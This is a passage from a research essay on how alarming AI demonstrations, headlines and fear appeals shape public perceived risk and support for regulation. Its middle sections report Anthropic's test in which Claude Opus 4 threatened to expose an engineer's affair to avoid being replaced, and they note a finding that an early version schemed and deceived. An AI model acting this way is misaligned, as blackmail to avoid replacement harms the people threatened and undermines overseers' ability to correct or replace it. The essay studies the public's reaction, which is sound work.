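Making people more afraid of AI may not make them want more regulation, because the influence could run in the other direction. Someone who thinks governments are neglecting AI has a good reason to fear that it will become uncontrollable. In the German survey, 60% of people who thought the EU rules weren't strict enough strongly feared losing control, compared with 29% of those who thought the rules were appropriate. Cremaschi and colleagues drew the arrow from fear to views on the rules, but data from a single survey often fit either direction equally well. They had also ruled out some arrows in advance, such as any from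 attitudes to AI back to a person's age or politics.

General distrust might explain why people who see AI as risky also want it regulated, since people who dislike big companies may expect the worst of AI and also want to restrain any powerful industry. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people with less trust in technology companies saw AI as riskier (a correlation of −0.37). However, trust in those companies had almost no relationship with wanting regulation (0.04), so distrust is unlikely to be the whole explanation in that survey. Bullock and colleagues held several kinds of trust constant and still found a strong link between perceived risk and support for regulation. This is some evidence against the distrust explanation, though a few survey questions can't fully measure how suspicious a person is.

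The wording of the American questions creates another problem. All four questions about risk were statements such as "Robots/AIs may be harmful to me personally", so agreeing always meant seeing a risk, and agreeing with the questions about bans always meant supporting one. People who tend to agree with any statement would therefore look both worried and in favour of bans, even if they had no opinion on either. The questions about slowing AI included one statement against regulation, which partly cancels out this tendency, and their link with perceived risk was weaker. That could have other causes, since the risk of extinction is arguably a better reason for a ban than for a slowdown. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that the survey's focus on risks and safety may have influenced people's answers, and that they can't test cause and effect with their data.

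### Novelty without dread

Lundgren and Tallberg's question about how predictable the consequences of AI are comes closest to testing novelty, since poor understanding is part of the unknown-risk factor. Perceived unpredictability correlated only weakly with perceived risk (0.21). People who found AI unpredictable more strongly preferred safety over innovation, but they were very slightly less likely to agree that AI requires regulation (a correlation of −0.07).

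These two results are compatible because the experiment made everyone choose some form of regulation, so someone who doubts that regulation works could still prefer safety rules to innovation rules. People who found AI unpredictable also tended to have less confidence in their government, which might explain why they were no keener on regulation. Even their preference for safety may partly reflect perceived risk, which the researchers didn't control for when comparing them with people who found AI predictable.

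Unfamiliarity with AI is another part of novelty, and surveys conflict on whether it goes with more support for regulation. In the American survey, people who came across AI less often were slightly more supportive of slowing it down, but the difference disappeared once Bullock and colleagues took trust into account. In other surveys, unfamiliarity went with less support. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who answered three factual questions about AI correctly were more supportive of regulation. In the German telephone survey, 92% of people who had recently seen or heard about AI in the media wanted legal requirements, compared with 82% of those who hadn't. People who know little about AI may not have thought much about regulating it.

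Novelty therefore seems to predict demand for regulation much less well than perceived risk does. It may still affect how people interpret an incident, because with older hazards it better predicted whether they would take a small accident as a warning. None of these studies tested this for AI.

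## How does a demonstration turn into public alarm, and does the messenger matter?

People seldom form their views about AI alone, although researchers survey them individually. Most hear about a safety test or an incident from a headline, a friend or a politician, and the account may differ depending on the source. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) proposed a framework for tracing how information about a risk passes through such sources. They wanted to explain why some hazards that experts consider minor frighten the public, while others that do far more harm attract little interest.

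### From the event to the response

The *social amplification of risk* is the process by which media, institutions and social groups strengthen or weaken the public response to a risk. The idea comes from communications theory, in which a transmitter receives a signal, strengthens some parts, weakens or drops others, and passes it on. Kasperson and colleagues call the people and organisations that do this to news about risk "amplification stations".

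In the first stage, information about the risk passes through a series of people and organisations. Scientists and officials usually come first, and they can narrow the story by choosing what to study. In 1984, when Americans were worried about chemicals in food and groundwater, the Environmental Protection Agency focused its assessment of the fumigant ethylene dibromide on those two routes. The agency knew that leaded petrol was another significant source of exposure, but the public heard about tainted food and water. Journalists then give disproportionate coverage to rare and dramatic risks. Campaign groups and politicians connect the risk to causes their supporters already care about. Friends and colleagues can strengthen or weaken the story by helping people decide whether to take it seriously. Everyone who hears the story also shapes it, because they notice some parts, miss others and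 may pass it on.

Four features of the information can strengthen the public's response: volume, dispute among experts, drama and symbolism. Repeated stories keep attention on a risk whether or not they are accurate, and disputes among experts make people doubt that anybody understands the hazard. During the Three Mile Island accident, reports that a hydrogen bubble might blow the top off the reactor added drama. The mushroom cloud was already a familiar symbol of nuclear energy, and the Terminator is probably the equivalent for AI.

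In the second stage, people and institutions respond to the event. They interpret it using mental shortcuts and their own values, argue about it within political and social groups, and judge what it suggests about the wider risk. They may also start avoiding anything associated with the hazard. The secondary effects include protests, lost sales, higher insurance costs and new regulation, and these can reach people who had nothing to do with the event. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French cheesemakers celebrated at first, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than a quarter, regardless of who made it. Similarly, an incident at one AI company could lead to stricter rules for all of them.

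A stronger response doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, even though shutdown and startup are by far the riskiest parts of running a reactor.

### Why alarming news can fade

The same stations can weaken a response. Kasperson and colleagues' examples of attenuation include smoking, indoor radon gas and driving without a seat belt, all well-documented hazards that worried the public relatively little. Some attenuation is unavoidable, because nobody could cope if they took every risk they heard about seriously. But it can also leave a serious hazard without a remedy. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) describes research on the American opioid crisis, in which the warning signs grew before 2011 while the public response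 stayed muted. The problem later became a national emergency.

An AI demonstration can lose force at any point as it spreads. Researchers may put a worrying result deep in a long report, an editor may prefer another story, an expert may explain the result away, and a friend may turn it into a joke. People also seem to discount risks that feel distant and ambiguous, or whose scientific assessment they don't trust, and many warnings about future AI concern such risks. The 2022 article cites one study in which social media made a risk seem larger to some audiences and smaller to others. Opposite changes like these could cancel out in a national poll.

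Researchers have paid much less attention to benefits, but people can amplify or attenuate those too, according to a study of offshore wind power that the article also describes. Presumably a company that stages a showpiece hopes people will amplify the benefits.

### Believing something because other people seem to

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how public alarm can grow without new evidence. It builds on the *availability heuristic*, the mental shortcut of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. An *availability cascade* begins when people express a belief about a risk and others repeat it. The repetition makes examples easier to recall, so the belief seems more plausible and more people repeat it.

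People join in public alarm for two reasons. Some know little about the subject and sensibly treat other people's beliefs as evidence. Others have doubts but keep quiet because they want approval or fear criticism. Suppose an office worker reads that an AI model blackmailed an engineer and tells his colleagues that AI is out of control. One colleague knows nothing about AI and believes him. Another suspects the story is exaggerated but nods because she doesn't want to defend AI companies to her colleagues. A newcomer then meets three people who seem to believe AI is out of control, although only one has read anything about it and another has doubts.

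Kuran and Sunstein think that joining a cascade can be rational, and that the belief it spreads may be true or false. They also note that people with good information of their own may not be swayed, and that a cascade can stay within one region, social group or core of activists. A demonstration could therefore convince people who already follow AI safety that everyone is alarmed, when most of the country hasn't heard of it.

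*Availability entrepreneurs* are people who deliberately try to start cascades. Environmental groups do this when they use Three Mile Island to argue for stricter regulation, and businesses do it when they publicise unusually large damages awards to win support for limiting lawsuits. With AI, the term could apply to both a campaigner sharing a frightening safety test and a company promoting an astonishing product.

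### A framework that can explain almost anything

One objection to the social amplification framework is that it fits any outcome, because researchers can say that stations amplified the risk if a demonstration leads to alarm and attenuated it if it doesn't. In 1988, Kasperson and colleagues left open whether a theory built on their framework would ever predict public responses to a new risk. The 2022 article calls it a framework, not a theory, and reports that the opioid researchers found it useful for organising history but not for prediction. The framework's defenders reply that even if it predicts nothing, it helps researchers find hypotheses to test.

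Researchers have tested the hypothesis that more media coverage raises perceived risk. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes a study by Frewer, Miles and Marsh of reporting on genetically modified food. As reporting increased, people saw more risk and less benefit. When it declined, perceived risk seemed to fall again, but people continued to see less benefit for at least a year. This gives the hypothesis some support, and suggests that a demonstration could affect how useful people think AI is even after their alarm has passed.

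People can pay attention to a demonstration without becoming alarmed. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* cites an argument by Wardman and Löfstedt that a message can spread further on social media without amplifying the risk to the same degree. An essay from the James Hutton Institute raises the related question of whether media coverage or the risk itself grows. Ninety million views of a video measure its coverage, but finding out whether viewers became more worried or wanted stricter rules requires asking them.

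It is also hard to say when a response to AI is too strong or too weak. Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is a "true" risk that society then distorts, but their examples mostly compare public concern with experts' assessments. That comparison works reasonably well for radon, since experts largely agree about it. Experts disagree widely about the dangers of advanced AI, so people may not agree on whether a public reaction is amplified or overdue.

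### The blackmail test and its headlines

The May 2025 test in which Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal an engineer's affair is a good example because the original report and the coverage are easy to compare. Anthropic invented the company and the emails, and told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. It also designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced.

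In one version, the emails said the new system was more capable and shared the model's values, and the model still used blackmail in 84% of runs. It did so more often when the emails implied that the new system had different values. Earlier models also made such threats, but less often.

Anthropic also reported that the model strongly preferred ethical options, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, when it had them. It found that extreme actions were rare and hard to elicit, and that the model almost always took them openly. The company concluded that its concerns about the model didn't amount to a major new risk.

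Reporters and editors then had to fit this into a headline. Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025) kept the most important condition, that the blackmail was simulated. BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* kept the threat of removal but left out the fictional company, the instruction about goals and the lack of other options. The headline of Nolan (2025), *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*, could easily lead a reader to conclude that the engineer and the affair were real. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) comes close to what such a test can establish, because it describes an ability and not a habit, though it too leaves out the conditions.

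*New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You* (Shibu, 2025) changed the result the most. Its full headline turned the result into a prediction about what would happen if the reader tried to shut the model down. The line below the headline included the 84% figure and the fact that the model had to choose between blackmail and deactivation. But the scenario was designed to leave only those two choices, so the rate can't show what is likely to happen to a customer.

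Most of the conditions missing from the headlines were in the articles. The BBC's article included nearly all of them, along with Anthropic's view that this wasn't a major new risk. People who saw only a headline in a news feed missed these details, and so did anyone they told. The 2022 article on social amplification describes an experiment in which messages became shorter and less accurate as they passed along a chain of ten people.

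The headlines amplified some parts of Anthropic's 120-page report and attenuated others, leaving some findings out altogether. Anthropic placed many of its most concerning findings in a different category. Early versions of the model had readily followed harmful instructions, such as requests to plan terrorist attacks, and an outside tester, Apollo Research, had advised against releasing an early version because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic said it had largely fixed the problem with harmful instructions before release. A summary at the top of Nolan's article covered the harmful requests and the fix, but none of the five headlines mentioned any of these findings. That may be because of the fix, but a machine that threatens to expose an affair also makes a better story.

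The response was just as mixed. Aengus Lynch, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote on X that models from all the leading developers did the same thing, which made the finding a warning about the whole technology rather than one product. In *System Card*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recommended the report to readers who wanted "some enjoyable hard science fiction". The story returned to the news in May 2026, when Elon Musk responded to Anthropic's findings that some internet writing had made such behaviour worse. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk jokingly blamed Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about superintelligent AI, and then suggested that he might be partly to blame himself. People were still discussing the test a year later, but this isn't evidence that it frightened many people or made them want new rules.

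### Was the test contrived?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, thinks the alarm was manufactured. In Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, he discusses Anthropic's wider research on such behaviour in several leading models. He says the researchers revised their prompt more than 200 times to get a "headline-grabbing result" and left blackmail as the only logical choice. In his view, the AI was following instructions, not scheming. He also points out that a year later nobody had seen such blackmail outside a test.

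Anthropic's May 2025 report was open about the scenario being artificial and described how the researchers had built it. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends this kind of research more directly. It argues that the tests are meant to find out whether a model can behave in a certain way at all, and under what circumstances, rather than how it usually behaves. On this view, a result can be useful even if it took hundreds of attempts, and researchers could even measure how long it takes people to elicit the behaviour, to get some idea of how likely it is.

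This is a good answer to the charge that the test was worthless. Car makers crash cars into walls on purpose, and nobody thinks the results are fake. But a crash test doesn't measure how often cars crash, and Sacks is right that if researchers keep revising a scenario until it produces a behavior, the rate in the final version doesn't show how often a model would behave that way in ordinary use. He is less convincing about the instructions, because the researchers in the May 2025 test told the model to consider its goals but didn't tell it to threaten anyone.

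The lack of real cases suggests that blackmail is uncommon in normal use, but it is weak evidence about more capable models or other kinds of misbehaviour. For example, the agents that hacked Hugging Face didn't blackmail anyone, but their attack was a real event, not a fictional scenario.

### Executives, officials and real events

People judge a message partly by who it comes from. Kasperson and colleagues suggest that people may listen to a claim about risk from a group of Nobel laureates but not to one in a nuclear industry press release. In *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk*, Sandman, Miller and colleagues (1993) tested part of this idea by giving New Jersey residents invented news stories about chemical hazards. The facts about the risk stayed the same, but the state environmental agency's official was open and helpful in some versions and secretive or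 dismissive in others.

In the first experiment, with 86 people, this made little or no difference to how serious they thought the risk was. In the second, with 156 people, the average rating rose from 2.65 to 4.96 on a six-point scale. However, the official in that version was almost absurdly rude, the story also described furious residents, and participants couldn't look back at it while answering. In the third, with 595 people and more realistic stories, there was a small effect on perceived risk but none on willingness to spend $500 on water testing. Even so, the official's behaviour and the residents' anger affected perceived risk more than making the spill about 100,000 times worse, which had no detectable effect.

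Readers who disliked the official may not have believed his reassurances, which would be reasonable. The experiments also didn't measure attitudes toward regulation. For AI, they suggest that a company's evasive response to an incident could alarm people more than the technical details do, though the effect could be anywhere from slight to very large.

An executive who calls his own product dangerous could come across as unusually honest or as having a hidden motive. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women reacted to such warnings in July and August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they hear it.

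The first-round script cited warnings from Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face hack. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks had seemed like conjecture in the first round, but now participants found them believable, and several mentioned films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*. Engagious describes the persuasive effect as sizable.

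This evidence is only suggestive, because Engagious gives no number of participants and didn't randomly assign people to hear one version or the other. It also changed more than the messenger. In the second script, it acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. Most importantly, an executive's warning is an opinion about the future, while the hack had already happened. Conservatives may have distrusted the executives or just wanted evidence. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give people the same account of the hack from different messengers.

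The groups also can't show that the account increased support for regulation, because in the first round participants already backed all six policies that Engagious described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Perceived risk changed instead, as one would expect when support had little room to rise. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly even after hearing about the hack, and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently, and one woman asked who was regulating the regulators.

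### Warnings as advertising

People are understandably suspicious of AI companies' warnings, because a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also promoting it as powerful. In the Washington Examiner's *Security expert*, a security specialist dismisses Anthropic's dire warnings about its own AI as hype. Anthropic replied with results from its model Mythos Preview. In a month, the company and about 50 partners used it to find more than 10,000 severe vulnerabilities in important software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 problems in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model. These figures are good evidence against the claim that the danger was imaginary, but the warnings could easily have been good for business too.

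A broader form of the charge concerns warnings of human extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it from a *Nature* editorial and other criticism. The critics argue that these warnings attract investment, make companies look responsible, let executives dominate the debate about rules, and distract from harms that AI already causes, such as misinformation and loss of privacy. If they are right, frightening demonstrations could help the companies that the rules are supposed to restrain.

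Swoboda and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that the warnings cause the investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. Many signatories of a well-known 2023 statement on extinction risk were academics and others with no AI company to promote. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, so the paper isn't entirely disinterested either, but its point about cause is still a good one. News that a product may threaten to expose an engineer's affair also seems a strange way to advertise it.

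A warning from someone with a motive to exaggerate may still be true, but the motive is a reason to check it. An incident that outsiders have investigated is easier to check than an executive's opinion, which may be one reason the account of the hack worked better.

### Is it right to frighten people?

Safety advocates who share frightening demonstrations can argue that people need to know about a danger before they can act on it. If the public underestimates a serious risk, a vivid and accurate demonstration brings its views closer to the evidence. Kuran and Sunstein accept that campaigns of this kind often benefit society by overcoming apathy and starting debates about neglected problems. Staying quiet or reassuring people also has drawbacks. In British workshops on removing carbon dioxide from the air, participants kept returning to earlier assurances about fracking ("but they told us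 it was safe") and trusted experts on the new technology less as a result.

One argument against these methods is that they also work for exaggerated claims. Kuran and Sunstein warn that cascades can produce lasting false beliefs and wasteful or even harmful laws. Kasperson and colleagues quote the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them. An advocate who spreads a misleading story may get a bad law passed, or may be found out and have their next warning ignored. Even if neither happens, using fear to get around people's judgement shows them little respect.

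To limit the damage from cascades, Kuran and Sunstein propose a public database of scientific information about risks and better protection for officials from sudden mass demands. This assumes that experts can identify the right priorities. *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and two colleagues, 2006) disagrees with them about how much experts should decide. It argues that risk regulation also endorses some cultural values over others, and that expert cost-benefit analysis hides this. It calls for regulation that is rational but also responds to a public with diverse values. That seems particularly relevant to AI, since experts could agree on the chance of a disaster and still have no special authority on how much risk to accept for faster progress.

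None of this makes frightening demonstrations wrong in themselves. The main concern is whether people who see only the short version would feel misled if they read the long one. Someone who publishes a test can't control every headline, but they can predict which sentence journalists will quote and put the main conditions in it. Semafor, for example, conveyed the main condition of the blackmail test with the words "in simulations".

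## What do experiments find when people are shown or told alarming things about AI?

Several teams have run survey experiments on alarming messages about AI since 2024, but they mostly used text instead of demonstrations and usually focused more on perceived risk than on support for regulation.

### What one alarming article changed

The clearest evidence on regulation comes from an experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025. In May 2024, the researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans from an online panel matched to the census on age, gender, education, region and race. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. A control group of 1,330 then went straight to the questions. Another 877 people first read an invented news article of about 400 words on the harm AI could do, which covered serious errors, unfeeling robots, more surveillance and students who no longer learn to write.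 A third group read about AI's benefits.

Everyone answered on seven-point scales. The table shows how far the average answer in the alarmed group differed from the control group's.

| Question | Effect of the alarming article |
|---|---|
| Will AI be good for jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life? | −0.80 |
| Do AI's benefits outweigh its risks? | −0.67 |
| Do you support developing AI further? | −0.67 |
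| Should scientists understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI? | +0.31 |
| How important is it for the federal government to regulate AI? | +0.21 |

The article lowered people's opinion of AI three to four times as much as it raised the importance they gave to regulation. The effect on regulation is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008), but it is small, about a tenth of a standard deviation judging by the group sizes and p-value.

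The effect is also smaller than the earlier correlations would suggest. In Bullock and colleagues' survey, each extra point of perceived risk went with about half a point more support for slowing AI. Here, each one-point drop in people's opinion of AI went with a quarter to a third of a point more support for regulation. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough. A ceiling effect could explain some of the gap, since many people in the control group may already have thought regulation very important. Some people may also have come to dislike AI without gaining any faith in the government's ability to regulate it.

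The effect of the alarming article is probably real, although the way the researchers excluded participants could have inflated it. They removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but couldn't do this in the control group, which had no article to read. If hasty participants care less about regulation, removing them would raise average support only in the groups that read articles. But the researchers applied the same rule to people who read about AI's benefits, and that group supported regulation no more than the control group did. Georgia State University paid for the survey, and the researchers have no obvious stake in the answer.

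The article was about fairly ordinary harms, though. It contained no demonstration and nothing about human extinction.

### Do extinction warnings distract people from present harms?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, with 10,800 people in total, on the critics' claim that such narratives distract people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

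Participants in the treatment groups saw five headlines, each with a short introduction. Depending on the group, the headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the quality of the writing similar across the treatment groups.

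The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31, but that rise could be due to chance once the researchers corrected for the many hypotheses they were testing.

The experiments found no consistent sign that extinction headlines distract people from AI's present harms. In the first, people who saw the headlines rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points. In the second, they thought present harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points out of ten, though this result narrowly missed significance after correction. A real effect should have reappeared in the third and largest experiment, but the difference there was small, went the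 other way and could easily have been chance.

Hoes is unlikely to have wanted results that favored extinction warnings, since her announcement of the paper, quoted in the essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, contrasts current threats with "sci-fi doom".

This result applies to individuals, however. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that extinction warnings might still affect which problems institutions fund and regulate. A survey respondent can give two risks a high rating, but a regulator with a fixed number of staff may have to choose between them.

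Participants in all the groups thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, but that the two would be about equally serious if they happened. The second finding is strange, and it doesn't fit with Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey, in which voters expected existential risks to do much more damage. Perhaps a ten-point scale leaves too little room to distinguish something very bad from the end of civilisation.

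Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants whether they supported AI policies and whether they would sign a petition for responsible AI development. The main text of their article gives no results for either question, so these experiments, the largest on alarming messages about AI, are mostly evidence about perceived risk.

### Fear and belief in a remedy

For decades, psychologists have studied *fear appeals*, messages that try to persuade people by describing a threat. Most of this research is about health. In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the *extended parallel process model* to explain why some fear appeals work and others don't.

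According to the model, people first judge how bad a threat would be and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor, they ignore the message. If it frightens them, they consider whether the suggested remedy would work and whether they could carry it out. If they believe both, they try to deal with the danger. Otherwise they deal with their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or deciding that someone is trying to manipulate them. For example, a smoker who reads about lung cancer and a good way to quit may try that method, but one who has already failed to quit six times may just stop reading the warnings.

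AI fits the model imperfectly, because one person can do little about it. The remedy is usually a law, so a frightened person has to believe that somebody would pass and enforce the law and that it would work. As the British poll on confidence in government showed, many people doubt this. Viral demonstrations also tend to come without a remedy. The headlines about the blackmail test described a threat but nothing anyone could do about it.

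An Oxford student's experiment with 1,200 Americans, run for a master's dissertation, comes close to testing the model on AI. The student randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe if people misuse it or lose control of it. The fearful article was only about the danger, the hopeful one emphasised promising ways to reduce it, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

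The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one. Readers of the fearful article were a third as likely as the control group to give extinction risk from AI the lowest rating on a seven-point scale, and 9% of them gave it the highest, compared with 2% of the control group.

All three articles raised support for having a federal agency regulate AI in the way that the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, but average support was highest after the hopeful one, which suggests that support doesn't simply follow perceived risk. The differences in support between the three articles could be chance, however. Readers who felt more fear tended to support regulation more, but so did those who thought it would be effective and those who found the article credible. These two beliefs seem to have made up for the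 fear that the hopeful article didn't produce.

For a six-month pause on some AI development, by contrast, the fearful article had the strongest effect, and people who felt hopeful were less supportive. This makes sense because someone who has just read that researchers are making progress has less reason to want a pause. A frightening demonstration might therefore raise support for a pause more than support for a regulator, at least among people who doubt that regulators are any good.

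This evidence for the model is promising but not strong. The study used only one article of each kind, so some other difference between them could have affected the results. The student randomised which article people read, but not the feelings and beliefs it produced, so the explanation in terms of fear and effectiveness rests on correlations. The student also admits to testing too many things without firm hypotheses, and presents the results partly as advice for people who communicate AI risk.

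People who read only about the danger still supported regulation more than the control group did, contrary to the model's prediction that fear without a remedy leads to denial. This agrees with the main meta-analysis of fear appeals, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015), which combined results from 127 articles and 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations compared with a milder message or none, so the average person who got the frightening message was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was larger when the message also described something people could do, but it was still positive when it didn't, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

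They also found larger effects on actions people take once than on actions they have to repeat. Agreeing with a pollster that AI needs a regulator takes a few seconds, but a single fright may not last the months it takes to follow a bill through Congress.

Some frightening messages could also lower people's opinion of a remedy. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) questioned participants before and after they read seven or eight pages. One group read pages from a paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of the danger, and Anthropic's report on its wider blackmail research. The researchers kept the answers of 97 people in this group who passed a reading test.

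After people read frightening pages about AI, their view of its effect on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, and their confidence that testing can prevent harm from AI fell by 0.32 points. The pages seem to have caused the fall in confidence, although the questions about testing were different before and after. People who read neutral articles answered the same two sets of questions, and their confidence rose by 0.13 to 0.27 points, so the fall probably didn't happen because the second set was harder to agree with.

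Independent testing is one of the most popular measures for regulating AI. It would be odd if evidence of dangerous behaviour reduced support for it, because testing revealed the behaviour in Anthropic's report. People who lose confidence in testing might want less of it, or they might want something stronger, such as a ban, but Hou and colleagues didn't ask about either.

Compared with the groups given neutral articles, people who read the frightening pages also became more worried about humans losing control of AI. Their agreement with statements about this fell by 0.14 points, but the later statements were more extreme than the earlier ones (one was that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off), and agreement in the neutral groups fell by between 0.29 and 0.75 points.

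### When people choose between messages

Some advocates think campaigners should talk less about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that three years of extinction warnings haven't mobilised the public, and that messages about jobs and children would do better. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to build public pressure for rules on AI, so they are criticising their own side's approach.

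In October 2025, researchers tested 18 short messages on 1,063 American adults, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Participants answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling. This method, called *maximum difference scaling*, makes people choose between messages. If they rated each message separately, they might give nearly all of them high marks.

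Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. Among people aged 18 to 24, they came fourth out of six.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain this with three ideas from psychology. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Their test can't show which of these, if any, is right. The first fits rather badly with the result for weapons of mass destruction, which also involve mass death but did noticeably better than existential risk. Perhaps people can picture a bomb more easily than AI ending humanity.

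The ranking also can't show whether any message changed anyone's mind. There was no control group, and a forced choice puts some theme last even if every message is persuasive. Hoes and Gilardi's participants also thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, but the extinction headlines still had a measurable effect on them.

Popularity in the test may not lead to political action either. In the Seismic Foundation's focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason to act politically. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position.

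This research suggests that people respond to concrete examples, which is its most useful finding for viral demonstrations. A safety test or an incident can be concrete even when it is about losing control of AI, because it involves a particular system doing a particular thing. Consistent with this, participants in the Engagious focus groups found catastrophic risks more believable after hearing about the Hugging Face hack.

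### A talk at Harvard

One result looks much more dramatic than the others. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then had a longer conversation in which Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department put counterarguments to him, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50% to 70%.

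Much of that rise comes from how the researchers measured it. People chose one of seven ranges, and they treated each answer as the midpoint of its range. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, so it rose 20 points, but a few people crossing 60% could have been enough to move it. The mean rose only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 stayed in the same range, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

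The audience was also self-selected, since people who attend a talk about human extinction are usually already interested in the idea. Before Soares spoke, their median estimate was 50%, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The Harvard question included the assumption that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded, which probably raised the estimates. Before the talk, 93% of the audience also agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

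There was no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. About half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from the comparison because they didn't answer both surveys.

Fifteen people in the audience said they had heard only a little about the subject before. Nine of them raised their estimates, none lowered them, and the group's average rose by 12 points. Of the ten people who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. These groups are tiny, but the pattern is plausible, and most of the public has probably thought about AI and extinction less than that audience had.

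Total agreement on the question about global priorities had little room to rise and went from 93% to 96%, but the share who agreed *strongly* rose from 73% to 85%. Kestin and Soares didn't ask about regulation.

In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson, an advocate who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, gave each of 100 people one of four short texts about AI risk. After about three minutes, 79% said the text had made them more concerned, and 81% said it had made them more supportive of federal regulation.

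These figures are close to useless as a measure of persuasion. Wilson asked people whether reading the text had affected their views, without recording those views beforehand, and offered three ways of answering "more" and only one of answering "less". Twenty of the participants were his friends and relatives. The *Science Communication* experiment, which had a control group and far more participants, found an effect of a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale. If three minutes of alarming reading really made four-fifths of people keener on regulation, polls would swing sharply after every major AI story.

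### Does it matter how vivid the message is?

The best recent test of whether watching something alarming affects people more than reading about it concerns foreign policy rather than AI risk. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) describes an experiment in which people received the same kind of scenario in one of four forms: an AI-generated video, a long text with AI-generated pictures, a long text without pictures, or a short text.

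The researchers couldn't distinguish the video's effects from those of the plain long text, and the video did marginally worse than the text with pictures. They had expected it to produce the strongest emotions and the largest changes in policy preferences. All three longer versions had more effect than the short one on everything the researchers measured except attentiveness. The effect seems to depend on how much people take in, and a long text can provide as much as a video.

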